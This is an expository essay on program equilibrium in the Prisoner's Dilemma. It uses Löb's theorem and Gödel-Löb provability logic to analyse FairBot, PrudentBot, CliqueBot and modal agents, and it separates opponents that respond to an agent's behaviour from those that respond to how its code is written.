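# Extensional and intensional opponents among agents that cooperate by proof

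## Programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma by proof

Open-source game theory is the study of games whose players are computer programs that can read each other's source code. Its standard example is the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to Cooperate (C) or Defect (D) without seeing the other's choice. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When the players are programs that receive each other's code as input, the usual argument for defecting is no longer enough to show that a player should defect, because a program can base its choice on the opponent's code.

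A program that reads its opponent's code may use it only to predict what the opponent will do, which logicians call an extensional response. It may also react to how the code is written, even to the spelling of a variable, and so treat two opponents differently although they act alike in every game. Logicians call this an intensional response. The distinction matters when judging how well a program plays, because it seems unfair to test a program against an opponent that punishes the spelling of a variable rather than defection. A small program called FairBot is enough to introduce most of the logic needed to make this idea of fairness precise.

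### The game

The modern theory starts from a paper by Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. They quote an older argument by J. V. Howard in which mutual defection gives each player 1 and mutual cooperation gives each player 2. With 3 for a player who defects alone and 0 for a player who cooperates alone, the table is complete (X's payoff comes first):

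| | Y cooperates | Y defects |
|---|---|---|
| **X cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **X defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Only the order of the four numbers matters. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, write this order as T > R > P > S, which here is 3 > 2 > 1 > 0. On this table, defecting earns one point more than cooperating, whichever choice the opponent makes.

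Suppose you write a program X and somebody else writes a program Y. Each program receives the other's source code and returns C or D, and you collect X's winnings. The two simplest programs ignore their input. CooperateBot always returns C, and DefectBot always returns D. DefectBot never scores less than 1, but an opponent that reads its code gains nothing by letting it score more.

In the 1980s Howard and R. Preston McAfee each found a program, now known as CliqueBot, that does better than DefectBot without risking a payoff of 0. It cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so two CliqueBots written differently defect against each other and get 1 each. A more natural plan is to run the opponent's code and see what it does, but if both programs do this, neither ever finishes. To avoid this, Barasz and colleagues study programs that look for a proof about what the opponent will do.

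### Agents as formulas of arithmetic

Direct arguments about programs that call on each other's code get messy, so Barasz and colleagues move the game into arithmetic. They use Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard axiom system for the natural numbers, which has axioms for addition and multiplication and a principle of induction. A fixed Gödel numbering gives every formula of PA its own number. An agent is then a formula with one free variable, a gap where a number can go.

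To match agent X against agent Y, we substitute Y's Gödel number, which serves as Y's source code, into X's gap. This gives a sentence, X(Y), that is either true or false of the natural numbers. If it is true, X cooperates with Y, written X(Y) = C. If it is false, X defects, written X(Y) = D.

*Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues), a workshop version of the same work, notes that this excludes no programs, since a formula of arithmetic can represent any program. It also lets in some agents that no computer could run, such as one whose action depends on a search through infinitely many proofs. Programs that search only proofs up to some fixed length can imitate these agents, and leaving out the limit makes the logic much simpler.

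CooperateBot can be written as the formula x = x, which is true for every number, so it always cooperates. DefectBot can be written as the negation of that formula, so it always defects. For every agent X, PA proves CooperateBot(X) = C and DefectBot(X) = D.

Other agents have to refer to themselves. If an agent's action depends on whether the opponent cooperates with *it*, its definition must contain its own number, which looks circular. Quining, named after programs that print their own source code, makes this possible. In arithmetic it rests on Gödel's diagonal lemma: for any formula P(x) there is a sentence ψ such that PA proves ψ ↔ P(the Gödel number of ψ). So ψ is equivalent to the statement that ψ itself has the property P. Kleene's second recursion theorem gives the corresponding result for programs. Kavvos (2017), in *Intensionality, Intensional Recursion, and the Gödel-Löb axiom*,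 contrasts this theorem, which gives a program access to a full copy of its own code, with ordinary recursion, in which a function uses some of its own values.

### What PA proves about its own proofs

PA ⊢ φ means that there is a proof of the sentence φ from the axioms of PA. Proofs are finite strings of symbols, so they have Gödel numbers too, and □φ abbreviates the sentence of arithmetic which means that some number encodes a PA proof of φ. The two notations are easy to confuse. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains that PA ⊢ φ is an assertion we make from outside the system, whereas □φ is a sentence that can occur as a line in a PA proof.

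Löb showed in 1955 how far the two go together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives his conditions:

- If PA ⊢ φ, then PA ⊢ □φ. Whenever a proof exists, PA can verify that it does.
- PA ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Proofs of φ → ψ and of φ combine into a proof of ψ.
- PA ⊢ □φ → □□φ. The first condition is itself something PA can prove.

The list does not include □φ → φ (if φ is provable, then φ). Every sentence of this form is true if PA is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, and hardly anyone doubts that it is. But PA cannot prove all of these sentences. By Löb's theorem, it proves □φ → φ exactly when it proves φ.

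**Löb's theorem.** If PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ.

In other words, PA proves "if φ is provable, then φ" only in the trivial case where it proves φ outright. The proof starts from the diagonal lemma, which supplies a sentence ψ such that PA ⊢ ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). Assume PA ⊢ □φ → φ. Then:

1. PA ⊢ □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), by applying the first two conditions to the definition of ψ.
2. PA ⊢ □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), by the second condition.
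3. PA ⊢ □ψ → □φ, because the third condition supplies □□ψ.
4. PA ⊢ □ψ → φ, by the assumption.
5. PA ⊢ ψ, since ψ is equivalent to the sentence on line 4.
6. PA ⊢ □ψ, by the first condition, and therefore PA ⊢ φ by line 4.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. Let φ be ⊥, a contradiction such as 0 = 1. Then □⊥ means that PA is inconsistent, and □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which means that PA is consistent. If PA proved its own consistency, Löb's theorem would give PA ⊢ ⊥. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency.

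PA+1 is PA together with the axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on, with PA+0 as another name for PA. These systems differ in what they prove even about simple agents. For example, PA proves that DefectBot(X) = D, so a PA proof of DefectBot(X) = C would make PA inconsistent. Proving that no such proof exists therefore requires proving that PA is consistent, which PA+1 can do but PA cannot.

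### FairBot

FairBot cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise it defects. In symbols, for every agent X,

PA ⊢ [FairBot(X) = C] ↔ □[X(FairBot) = C].

Vladimir Slepnev, posting as cousin_it, introduced FairBot on the forum LessWrong in 2010. FairBot can immediately prove that CooperateBot cooperates, so it cooperates and both score 2, although FairBot could have scored 3 by defecting. There is no proof that DefectBot cooperates, so FairBot defects against it and both score 1.

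FairBot's move against itself is harder to guess. Each copy cooperates if and only if there is a proof that the other does. Mutual cooperation would fit this definition, and at first mutual defection seems to fit it too. Let φ be the sentence FairBot(FairBot) = C. By the definition of FairBot, PA ⊢ □φ → φ, so PA ⊢ φ by Löb's theorem, and both copies cooperate.

That short argument relies on the two players being the same program, a case in which CliqueBot would have cooperated too. Barasz and colleagues therefore give a second proof for two FairBots with different code. Call them FB₁ and FB₂, let A be the sentence FB₁(FB₂) = C, and let B be the sentence FB₂(FB₁) = C. FB₂ cooperates if there is a proof that FB₁ cooperates with it, and this gives □A → B. The definition of FB₁ gives □B → A in the same way. Each sentence follows from the provability of the other, an arrangement they call a "Löbian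 circle". It closes in five lines:

1. PA ⊢ (□A → B) ∧ (□B → A). These are the two definitions.
2. PA ⊢ (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B). This follows from line 1 by propositional logic.
3. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B). A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A and a proof of B, by the first two of Löb's conditions.
4. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B). This chains line 3 to line 2.
5. PA ⊢ A ∧ B. This is Löb's theorem with A ∧ B in the place of φ.

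So both cooperate. The proof uses the code of the two programs only at line 1, which requires only that PA can verify that each program meets FairBot's definition. The programming language, variable names and Gödel numbering make no difference.

Even the proof systems may differ. Suppose FB₁ looks for proofs in one extension of PA and FB₂ in another. A PA proof of A is also a proof in FB₂'s system, so □A → B still holds, and □B → A holds for the same reason. The two systems can even contradict each other. Barasz and colleagues pair a FairBot that uses PA+1 with one that uses PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent, and the two still cooperate.

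The same reasoning does not prove mutual defection because both programs search for proofs of cooperation, as LaVictoire explains in a post also titled *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. FairBot cooperates when a proof exists and defects when there is none, and PA never proves that a proof is missing. An inconsistent system proves everything, so a proof in PA that some sentence has no proof would also prove that PA is consistent, which PA cannot do by Gödel's theorem. The mirror image of line 1 would be "if it is provable that the other defects, then this one defects", and PA cannot establish that. PA therefore does not prove that FairBot defects against any opponent, even DefectBot, although PA+1 does prove FairBot(DefectBot) = D.

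Critch showed that two copies of FairBot still cooperate when they search only for proofs up to a fixed length, provided that length is large enough. Duclaux and colleagues have since formalized the theory of such bounded programs in the proof checker Lean.

Unlike CooperateBot, FairBot cannot be exploited. Barasz and colleagues call an agent X *unexploitable* if there is no agent Y with X(Y) = C and Y(X) = D, so that X never gets the 0 in the table. If FairBot cooperates with Y, then PA ⊢ [Y(FairBot) = C]. If PA is sound, what it proves is true, so Y does cooperate with FairBot.

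LaVictoire's post requires only that the proof system be consistent, which is enough against opponents that always halt. If such an opponent returns D, PA can prove this by writing out the computation, so it cannot also prove that the opponent returns C unless PA is inconsistent. Consistency is not enough when agents can be arbitrary formulas. Suppose a FairBot that uses the axiom "PA is inconsistent" plays an agent whose formula is □⊥, whatever its input. That agent cooperates only if PA is inconsistent, so it actually defects. But its cooperation is an axiom of the FairBot's system, so the FairBot cooperates and scores 0. The system is consistent if PA is, but it is not sound.

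PA cannot prove that FairBot is safe from exploitation, because even a proof in PA that DefectBot never exploits FairBot would also prove that PA is consistent. We can see that FairBot is safe by reasoning outside PA and trusting PA.

### Extension and intension

FB₁ and FB₂ are different programs for the same job, and most programs have endless variants of this kind. *The Lambda Calculus* (2012), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares two rules that take a number x, one returning x + 1 and the other (x + 2) − 1. They return the same output for every number. In set theory a function is the set of its input-output pairs, so these two rules are the same function, but if a function is a rule for getting from input to output, they are two functions. The set of pairs is the *extension*, or what the program does. The rule, or how the function is given, is what logicians mean by *intension*.

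Operations on programs can also be extensional or intensional. Kavvos calls an operation intensional if it is "finer than equality", meaning that it can give different results for things that count as equal. Running a program on 7 is extensional, and both rules give 8. Counting a program's symbols is intensional, because x + 1 has three and (x + 2) − 1 has seven.

An opponent in the source-code game is also an operation on programs, one that returns C or D. A program's behavior here is the whole pattern of its actions against other agents. The formulas x = x and x + 0 = x are both CooperateBots, so an extensional opponent must treat them alike. An intensional opponent may cooperate with one and defect against the other, perhaps because it counts symbols or because, like CliqueBot, it compares the text with its own.

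Philosophers of language use "extensional" and "intensional" differently from logicians. They usually take the intension of an expression to be what it picks out in each possible world. Since arithmetic is the same in all possible worlds, x + 1 and (x + 2) − 1 then have the same intension. Writers on program games mostly use the words as logicians do.

Barasz and colleagues call an agent *behavioral* if it treats two opponents alike whenever PA proves that the two act alike. Benja Fallenstein, one of those colleagues, later wrote about decision problems in general, where an agent acts and its environment returns an outcome. Fallenstein called such a problem *extensional*, or "fair" in quotation marks, if the outcome depends only on the action and not on the source code behind it. An opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma is one example of such an environment. Both definitions are meant to capture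 the same idea, but they use provability at different points, so they do not always count the same opponents as fair.

The word "fair" is also used in two senses. FairBot got its name because it returns cooperation for provable cooperation, which is fair in the everyday sense. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) uses "G-fair" in a related way, for agents that reward cooperation they can verify. A fair *opponent*, in the sense Fallenstein marks with quotation marks, is one whose behavior does not depend on how a program is written, however badly it treats everyone. DefectBot is a fair opponent in this sense. Whether FairBot is one depends on which definition of a fair opponent is used.

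## Modal agents and how their matches are calculated

FairBot is safe from exploitation, but it gives up a point by cooperating with CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues looked for an agent that defects against CooperateBot but still cooperates with FairBot and with itself. They found PrudentBot, which cooperates with an opponent X if X passes both of these tests, and otherwise defects:

- **Cooperation test:** PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
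- **DefectBot test:** PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

The cooperation test makes PrudentBot unexploitable, for the same reason that FairBot is. The DefectBot test is meant to pick out opponents like CooperateBot, whose cooperation does not depend on what the other player does.

Barasz and colleagues argue that defecting against CooperateBot, an agent that always cooperates, need not be unkind, because many things in its role are not things anyone would want to reward. In their example, you have a cold and must decide whether to go out. The virus could mutate and put you in hospital, with a small chance of a full outbreak there, but it almost certainly won't. The payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma against a virus that plays CooperateBot, and "cooperating" means infecting your friends in return for the virus not making you sicker.

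PrudentBot's definition is short, but it was hard to find. In his post announcing the work of Barasz and colleagues, LaVictoire recalls that an earlier agent, Masquerade, had most of the properties they wanted but did not cooperate with the original FairBot. The group found nothing better until two members had written a program that calculates the result of a match. Such a program is possible because these agents are all modal agents, a class whose matches reduce to formulas in a simple logic.

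### Agents as modal formulas

The logic is Gödel-Löb provability logic (GL). Its formulas contain variables such as p and q, the constants ⊤ (true) and ⊥ (false), the usual connectives, and □. Besides the laws of propositional logic, it has two axiom schemes, □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ) and □(□φ → φ) → □φ, and a rule that lets us infer □φ once we have proved φ. The second scheme is Löb's theorem stated as an axiom.

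If GL proves a formula, then PA proves every sentence made by replacing the formula's variables with sentences of arithmetic. Robert Solovay proved the converse in 1976, so the theorems of GL are exactly the general laws of provability in PA. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi, 2026) gives a proof of Solovay's theorem that the proof checker Lean has verified.

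A formula is *fully modalized* if its variables occur only inside a □. So □p and ¬□(p → q) are fully modalized, but p ∧ □q is not.

**Definition.** An agent X is a *modal agent of rank k* if there are modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ of rank less than k, and a fully modalized formula φ(p, q₁, …, qₙ), such that for every agent Z,

PA ⊢ [X(Z) = C] ↔ φ([Z(X) = C], [Z(Y₁) = C], …, [Z(Yₙ) = C]).

The variable p means that the opponent cooperates with X, and each q means that the opponent cooperates with a particular other agent. The equivalence must hold for every opponent Z, whether or not Z is a modal agent. An agent of rank 0 cannot refer to other agents, so p is the only variable its formula can contain.

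| Agent | Formula | Lowest rank |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | ⊤ | 0 |
| DefectBot | ⊥ | 0 |
| FairBot | □p | 0 |
| PrudentBot | □p ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬q), where q is "the opponent cooperates with DefectBot" | 1 |

PrudentBot's formula needs only one kind of □, even though its DefectBot test uses PA+1. PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom ¬□⊥, so it proves a sentence exactly when PA proves that ¬□⊥ implies that sentence.

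The variables must appear inside □ because an agent that responded directly to its opponent's action could not exist. Suppose an agent M had the formula p, so that PA ⊢ [M(Z) = C] ↔ [Z(M) = C] for every Z. By the diagonal lemma, there is an agent Z that, whatever its input, cooperates if and only if M defects against Z. PA would prove that M cooperates with Z if and only if M defects against Z, which is a contradiction. M is the arithmetic counterpart of a program that runs its opponent's code.

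When FairBot plays an opponent that does the opposite of what FairBot does, FairBot finds no proof that the opponent cooperates, so it defects. The opponent therefore cooperates, and FairBot scores 3.

The other agents must have lower rank to avoid an infinite regress. If A₀ tested its opponents against A₁, A₁ tested its opponents against A₂, and so on without end, then working out one match with A₀ could require the results of infinitely many others. Ranks are natural numbers, so a chain of references to agents of ever lower rank has to stop.

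### Why each match has one result

When two modal agents meet, the definition gives one equation for each agent. For FairBot against itself, both equations are p ↔ □p, where p is the sentence FairBot(FairBot) = C. A solution to such an equation is called a *fixed point*. If every p is inside a □, the equation has exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence. An equation without a □ may have several solutions or none. For example, p ↔ p holds whether p is true or false, and p ↔ ¬p cannot hold.

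**Fixed point theorem.** Let φ(p, q₁, …, qₙ) be a formula in which p occurs only inside □. Then there is a formula ψ(q₁, …, qₙ), which does not contain p, such that GL ⊢ ψ ↔ φ(ψ, q₁, …, qₙ). If PA proves that two sentences of arithmetic both satisfy p ↔ φ(p, q₁, …, qₙ), it also proves that they are equivalent.

The solution of p ↔ □p is ⊤, which is why FairBot cooperates with itself. The solution of p ↔ ¬□p is ¬□⊥, so Gödel's sentence, which is equivalent to its own unprovability, is also equivalent to the consistency of PA.

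The theorem also allows an agent's rule to mention the agent's own action, as long as it does so inside a □. Barasz and colleagues show that we can always remove such a reference and get an ordinary modal agent of the same rank. James Payor proposed a rule of this type, which is to cooperate if PA proves "if it is provable that I cooperate, then my opponent cooperates". If x is the agent's own cooperation and p is the opponent's, this is x ↔ □(□x → p). The unique solution is □p, so, as the LessWrong post *Is there only one FairBot?* points out, Payor's agent is FairBot under another description.

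Theorem 4.7 of Barasz and colleagues applies the fixed point theorem to any match between modal agents. Let X and Y be modal agents with formulas φ_X and φ_Y, and suppose we have already worked out the matches against the lower-rank agents they refer to. X's equation gives X(Y) in terms of what is provable about Y(X), and Y's equation gives Y(X) in terms of what is provable about X(Y). Substituting Y's equation into X's leaves a single equation for X(Y), in which X(Y) appears on the right-hand side only inside □. The fixed point theorem supplies a solution ψ with no variables, and by uniqueness, PA proves that X cooperates with Y if and only if ψ.

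This argument depends only on the two agents' formulas and those of the agents they refer to, so the wording of the code makes no difference in any match between modal agents, just as it made none between two FairBots. Barasz and colleagues prove separately that modal agents are behavioral, which covers opponents that are not modal agents.

### Calculating a match level by level

To find out whether ψ is true, we could simplify it by hand using the laws of GL, but there is an easier method. Take a row of levels numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and give every sentence a truth value at every level. The connectives work as usual within a level, and □ looks down the row:

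□φ is true at level n if φ is true at every level below n.

There are no levels below level 0, so □φ is true at level 0 for every φ, even ⊥. At level 1, □⊥ is false because ⊥ is false at level 0. We can calculate the values one column at a time, since □φ is true at level n + 1 exactly when □φ and φ are both true at level n.

Level 0 represents a case in which PA is inconsistent and proves everything. At level 1, PA is consistent but PA+1 is not, because □□⊥ is still true. At level 2, PA+1 is consistent but PA+2 is not, and so on. In fact all these systems are consistent (if PA is sound), so no level describes the real situation exactly. But each formula contains only finitely many boxes, so from some level on it has its real truth value. The true result of a match is therefore the value that stays the same at all higher levels.

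The lower levels also show how strong a system has to be to prove the result. PA proves exactly the variable-free formulas that are true at every level, and PA+n proves exactly those that are true from level n on.

The values eventually stop changing. If □φ is false at some level, then φ is false at some lower level, which also makes □φ false at all higher levels. So each boxed sentence changes at most once, from true to false. The agents' actions are combinations of finitely many boxed sentences, so they can change only when one of these does.

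We can stop calculating columns once two neighbouring ones agree on every boxed sentence. The values of all the boxed sentences at one level determine their values at the next, so every later column will be the same. Until then, at least one boxed sentence turns false at each step, so a table with m boxed sentences settles by level m.

**FairBot against DefectBot.** DefectBot's cooperation is ⊥, so FairBot's formula □p becomes □⊥.

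| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| □⊥ | true | false | false |
| FairBot | C | D | D |
| DefectBot | D | D | D |

FairBot really defects. The C at level 0 is the reason why PA cannot prove this and PA+1 can.

**PrudentBot against CooperateBot.** CooperateBot cooperates with PrudentBot, so PrudentBot's cooperation test is □⊤. CooperateBot also cooperates with DefectBot, so ¬q is ⊥ and the DefectBot test is □(¬□⊥ → ⊥), which is equivalent to □□⊥.

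| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| □⊥ | true | false | false | false |
| Cooperation test | true | true | true | true |
| DefectBot test | true | true | false | false |
| PrudentBot | C | C | D | D |
| CooperateBot | C | C | C | C |

PrudentBot plays C at levels 0 and 1 and D at every level from 2 on, so it defects and scores 3. The two Cs don't show that it cooperates, because □⊥ changes between levels 0 and 1, so the table has not settled there. It has settled by level 2, since levels 2 and 3 agree in every row. PA+2 is the weakest of these systems that proves PrudentBot defects.

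**PrudentBot against FairBot.** As we just worked out, FairBot cooperates with DefectBot exactly when □⊥ is true. PrudentBot's DefectBot test is therefore □(¬□⊥ → ¬□⊥). The sentence inside the outer □ is true at every level, so FairBot passes.

| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| □⊥ (FairBot cooperates with DefectBot) | true | false | false |
| DefectBot test | true | true | true |
| Cooperation test | true | true | true |
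| PrudentBot | C | C | C |
| FairBot | C | C | C |

Once FairBot has passed the DefectBot test, PrudentBot cooperates if and only if FairBot provably cooperates, and FairBot cooperates if and only if PrudentBot provably cooperates. This is the Löbian circle again. Both actions are C at every level, so PA itself proves that the two agents cooperate.

**PrudentBot against itself.** We first need PrudentBot's action against DefectBot. In that match the cooperation test is □⊥, and DefectBot passes the DefectBot test at every level, so □⊥ gives PrudentBot's action, as it does FairBot's.

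| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| □⊥ (PrudentBot cooperates with DefectBot) | true | false | false |
| DefectBot test | true | true | true |
| Cooperation test | true | true | true |
| PrudentBot | C | C | C |

So PrudentBot cooperates with itself. Barasz and colleagues checked their results with the program two of them had written. Duclaux and colleagues report that a library by A. M. Berns (2026) formalizes modal agents in Lean.

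The tables show why the DefectBot test uses PA+1. In PA alone, the test for FairBot would be □¬□⊥, which means "PA proves its own consistency". This is true at level 0 and false from level 1 on. PrudentBot would then defect against FairBot and against itself, because its action against DefectBot has the same formula as FairBot's.

A system stronger than PA+1 would let PrudentBot cooperate with more agents. A comment on *Is there only one FairBot?* describes an agent with the formula □□p, which cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates. This agent cooperates with itself and is unexploitable if PA is sound. It has rank 0 because rank counts references to other agents, not the nesting of boxes.

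Against DefectBot, this agent's action is □□⊥, which is still true at level 1, where PA+1's extra axiom holds. PA+1 therefore cannot prove that the agent defects against DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against the agent. In their match, PrudentBot cooperates at the first two levels and the other agent at the first four, and each defects at every later level. The two would cooperate if the DefectBot test used PA+2. Barasz and colleagues note that we can strengthen the system used for this test as far as we like without making PrudentBot exploitable, because the cooperation test does not change.

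### Why PrudentBot looks at a third party

PrudentBot's formula refers to DefectBot, and Barasz and colleagues prove in their Theorem 4.10 that no formula of rank 0, meaning one without a reference of this kind, can achieve the same result.

**Theorem.** Let X be a modal agent of rank 0. If PA ⊢ [X(FairBot) = C], then PA ⊢ [X(CooperateBot) = C].

Since X has rank 0, its formula has the form φ(p). The proof compares what φ receives in the two matches:

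1. PA ⊢ [X(CooperateBot) = C] ↔ φ(⊤), because CooperateBot always cooperates.
2. PA ⊢ [X(FairBot) = C] ↔ φ(□[X(FairBot) = C]), because FairBot cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot.
3. PA ⊢ □[X(FairBot) = C]. By assumption there is a proof that X cooperates with FairBot, and PA can verify it.
4. PA ⊢ [X(FairBot) = C] ↔ φ(⊤). By line 3, the sentence inside φ on line 2 is provably equivalent to ⊤, and we may replace a sentence by a provably equivalent one even inside a □.
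5. PA ⊢ [X(CooperateBot) = C], from lines 1 and 4 and the assumption.

X's action depends only on whether its opponent provably cooperates with X. FairBot and CooperateBot both do, so X has to treat them alike.

X cannot escape this by cooperating with FairBot in a way that PA cannot prove, because FairBot would then find no proof and defect. Every rank-0 agent that achieves mutual cooperation with FairBot therefore also cooperates with CooperateBot, and gives up a point by doing so. PrudentBot can tell FairBot and CooperateBot apart because CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot and FairBot does not.

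The theorem does not show that an agent has to look at third parties just to exploit CooperateBot and cooperate with itself. A LessWrong post titled *yet more modal combat* describes an agent that looks only at the match it is playing, but uses two proof systems, for example PA and PA+1. If PA proves that the opponent cooperates, the agent defects. If PA does not prove it but PA+1 does, the agent cooperates. Otherwise it defects. With PA and PA+1 its formula is ¬□p ∧ □(¬□⊥ → p), which has rank 0. Against itself it gives:

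| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| □⊥ | true | false | false |
| PA proves cooperation | true | false | false |
| PA+1 proves cooperation | true | true | true |
| The agent | D | C | C |

The D at level 0 keeps PA from proving that the agent cooperates, so each copy can be proved to cooperate only in PA+1, and both cooperate. PA can prove that CooperateBot cooperates, so the agent defects against it at every level. Against FairBot, both players defect, as the theorem requires. FairBot cooperates only when PA proves that the agent cooperates, but PA could then also prove that FairBot cooperates, in which case the agent would defect. PrudentBot can cooperate with FairBot as well because it considers how its opponent plays against a third party.

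The DefectBot test is only a rough check on whether an opponent's cooperation depends on PrudentBot's own choice. A program that defects against the exact code of DefectBot and cooperates with everything else passes both tests, so PrudentBot cooperates with it and scores 2, although it would have scored 3 by defecting.

Because some modal agents test how their opponents act against third parties, an agent's action in one match can also affect its score in another. PrudentBot withholds cooperation from agents that cooperate with DefectBot. Another modal agent, TrollBot, cooperates only with agents that provably cooperate with DefectBot.

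## Opponents that respond to behavior and opponents that respond to code

PrudentBot and TrollBot both respond to how an opponent plays against DefectBot. They don't respond to how the opponent's code is written, though it may look unfair that they use a match in which neither takes part. Barasz and colleagues give two definitions that make the distinction between responding to behavior and responding to code precise.

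**Definition.** Agents Y and Z are *behaviorally equivalent* if, for every agent W, PA ⊢ [Y(W) = C] ↔ [Z(W) = C].

**Definition.** An agent X is *behavioral* if, whenever Y and Z are behaviorally equivalent, PA ⊢ [X(Y) = C] ↔ [X(Z) = C].

The first definition compares what Y and Z do to others, and the second compares what X does to Y and Z.

"Behavior" here means how an agent acts toward every possible opponent, modal or not, not just in the present match. PrudentBot can therefore be behavioral even though it treats FairBot and CooperateBot differently. FairBot and CooperateBot act differently against DefectBot, so they are not equivalent, and the definition does not limit how a behavioral agent treats opponents that are not equivalent.

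The definition also requires PA to prove that Y and Z act alike. FairBot and the □□p agent from *Is there only one FairBot?* both defect against DefectBot, but PA cannot prove that their formulas for cooperating with it, □⊥ and □□⊥, are equivalent. So the two agents are not behaviorally equivalent, and PrudentBot may treat them differently.

The PA proof may differ for each opponent W. For example, an agent might cooperate unless some PA proof of 0 = 1 has a smaller Gödel number than the opponent. For any particular opponent, PA proves that the agent cooperates, because there are only finitely many smaller numbers to check and none of them encodes such a proof. The agent is therefore behaviorally equivalent to CooperateBot. But PA cannot prove the single statement that the agent cooperates with every opponent, because this would amount to proving that PA is consistent.

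### Modal agents are behavioral

The proof that modal agents are behavioral rests on a fact about substitution, Lemma 4.5 of Barasz and colleagues.

**Substitution lemma.** Let φ(p₁, …, pₙ) be a modal formula. If PA ⊢ αᵢ ↔ βᵢ for each i, then PA ⊢ φ(α₁, …, αₙ) ↔ φ(β₁, …, βₙ).

We can check this by induction on the structure of φ. The ordinary connectives preserve provable equivalence, so only □ needs an argument. Suppose PA ⊢ α ↔ β. Löb's first condition gives PA ⊢ □(α ↔ β), and the second then gives PA ⊢ □α ↔ □β. So provably equivalent sentences remain provably equivalent inside any number of nested boxes.

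**Theorem 4.8.** Modal agents are behavioral.

Let X be a modal agent with formula φ, and let Y₁, …, Yₙ be the simpler agents to which φ refers. Let Z and Z′ be behaviorally equivalent. Then:

1. PA ⊢ [X(Z) = C] ↔ φ([Z(X) = C], [Z(Y₁) = C], …, [Z(Yₙ) = C]), by the definition of a modal agent.
2. PA ⊢ [X(Z′) = C] ↔ φ([Z′(X) = C], [Z′(Y₁) = C], …, [Z′(Yₙ) = C]), for the same reason.
3. PA ⊢ [Z(X) = C] ↔ [Z′(X) = C], and likewise with each Yᵢ in place of X, because Z and Z′ are equivalent.
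4. PA ⊢ [X(Z) = C] ↔ [X(Z′) = C], by the substitution lemma.

Line 3 uses only a few of the matches that behavioral equivalence covers. PrudentBot treats two opponents the same if they provably act alike against PrudentBot and DefectBot.

Logicians studied a similar property of formulas before anyone applied it to agents. They call a formula ρ(x) extensional if PA ⊢ ρ(⌜φ⌝) ↔ ρ(⌜ψ⌝) whenever PA ⊢ φ ↔ ψ, where ⌜φ⌝ is the Gödel number of φ. The formula "x is provable" is extensional, as we just saw.

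A method that goes back to Rosser lets us compute, for any φ consistent with PA, a sentence that PA + φ neither proves nor refutes. Replacing φ with an equivalent sentence may change the result. Joel Hamkins asked whether there is an extensional formula ρ such that ρ(⌜φ⌝) is always an undecided sentence of this kind. Kurahashi and Visser prove in *Extensional Independence* (2025) that there is none.

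Suppose such a ρ exists. By the diagonal lemma, there are sentences φ₀ and φ₁ such that PA ⊢ φ₀ ↔ ρ(⌜φ₀⌝) and PA ⊢ φ₁ ↔ ¬ρ(⌜φ₁⌝). PA + φ₀ proves ρ(⌜φ₀⌝), so PA + φ₀ must be inconsistent, and PA refutes φ₀. PA refutes φ₁ by the same reasoning. Two sentences that PA refutes are provably equivalent, so ρ(⌜φ₀⌝) and ρ(⌜φ₁⌝) are provably equivalent too. But PA proves ¬ρ(⌜φ₀⌝) from ¬φ₀ and ρ(⌜φ₁⌝) from ¬φ₁, so PA would be inconsistent.

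### CliqueBot

CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself, is the standard example of an agent that is not behavioral. A version of the diagonal lemma expresses CliqueBot as a formula of arithmetic K(x) such that PA ⊢ K(x) ↔ x = ⌜K⌝.

Now let R be the agent whose formula is x = ⌜K⌝, with K's Gödel number written out in full. R does not refer to itself. R and K both cooperate with K's code and nothing else, so they are behaviorally equivalent. But K cooperates with K and defects against R, because R's code is different. PA can verify both facts by comparing numbers. CliqueBot (K) is therefore not behavioral, and by Theorem 4.8 it is not a modal agent. Barasz and colleagues state this as Corollary 4.9.

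R is easy to confuse with a second CliqueBot, K₂, which is written differently from the first and compares its opponent's code with its own. The table gives each agent's action against the agent at the top of the column.

| | against K | against R | against K₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **K** | C | D | D |
| **R** | C | D | D |
| **K₂** | D | D | C |

CliqueBot (K) and R have identical rows, so they make the same move against every opponent. Their columns differ because some opponents treat them differently. CliqueBot, for example, defects against R while R cooperates with it. R is therefore exploitable, while CliqueBot is unexploitable, even though the two are behaviorally equivalent.

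Levine calls CliqueBot "a poor citizen" for refusing to cooperate with a functionally identical agent in a different format. Under the definitions above, R is such an agent. K₂ is not, because it defects against K, while K cooperates with itself. A behavioral agent could treat K and K₂ differently, so the defection between these two differently written CliqueBots does not by itself prove that CliqueBot responds to code. The match between K and R does prove it, because K defects against R even though the two are functionally identical.

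The defection between K and K₂ shows how brittle this kind of cooperation is. LaVictoire and colleagues report that Howard wrote his program in BASIC and McAfee wrote his as a formula of recursion theory, so even the first two CliqueBots would not have recognized each other.

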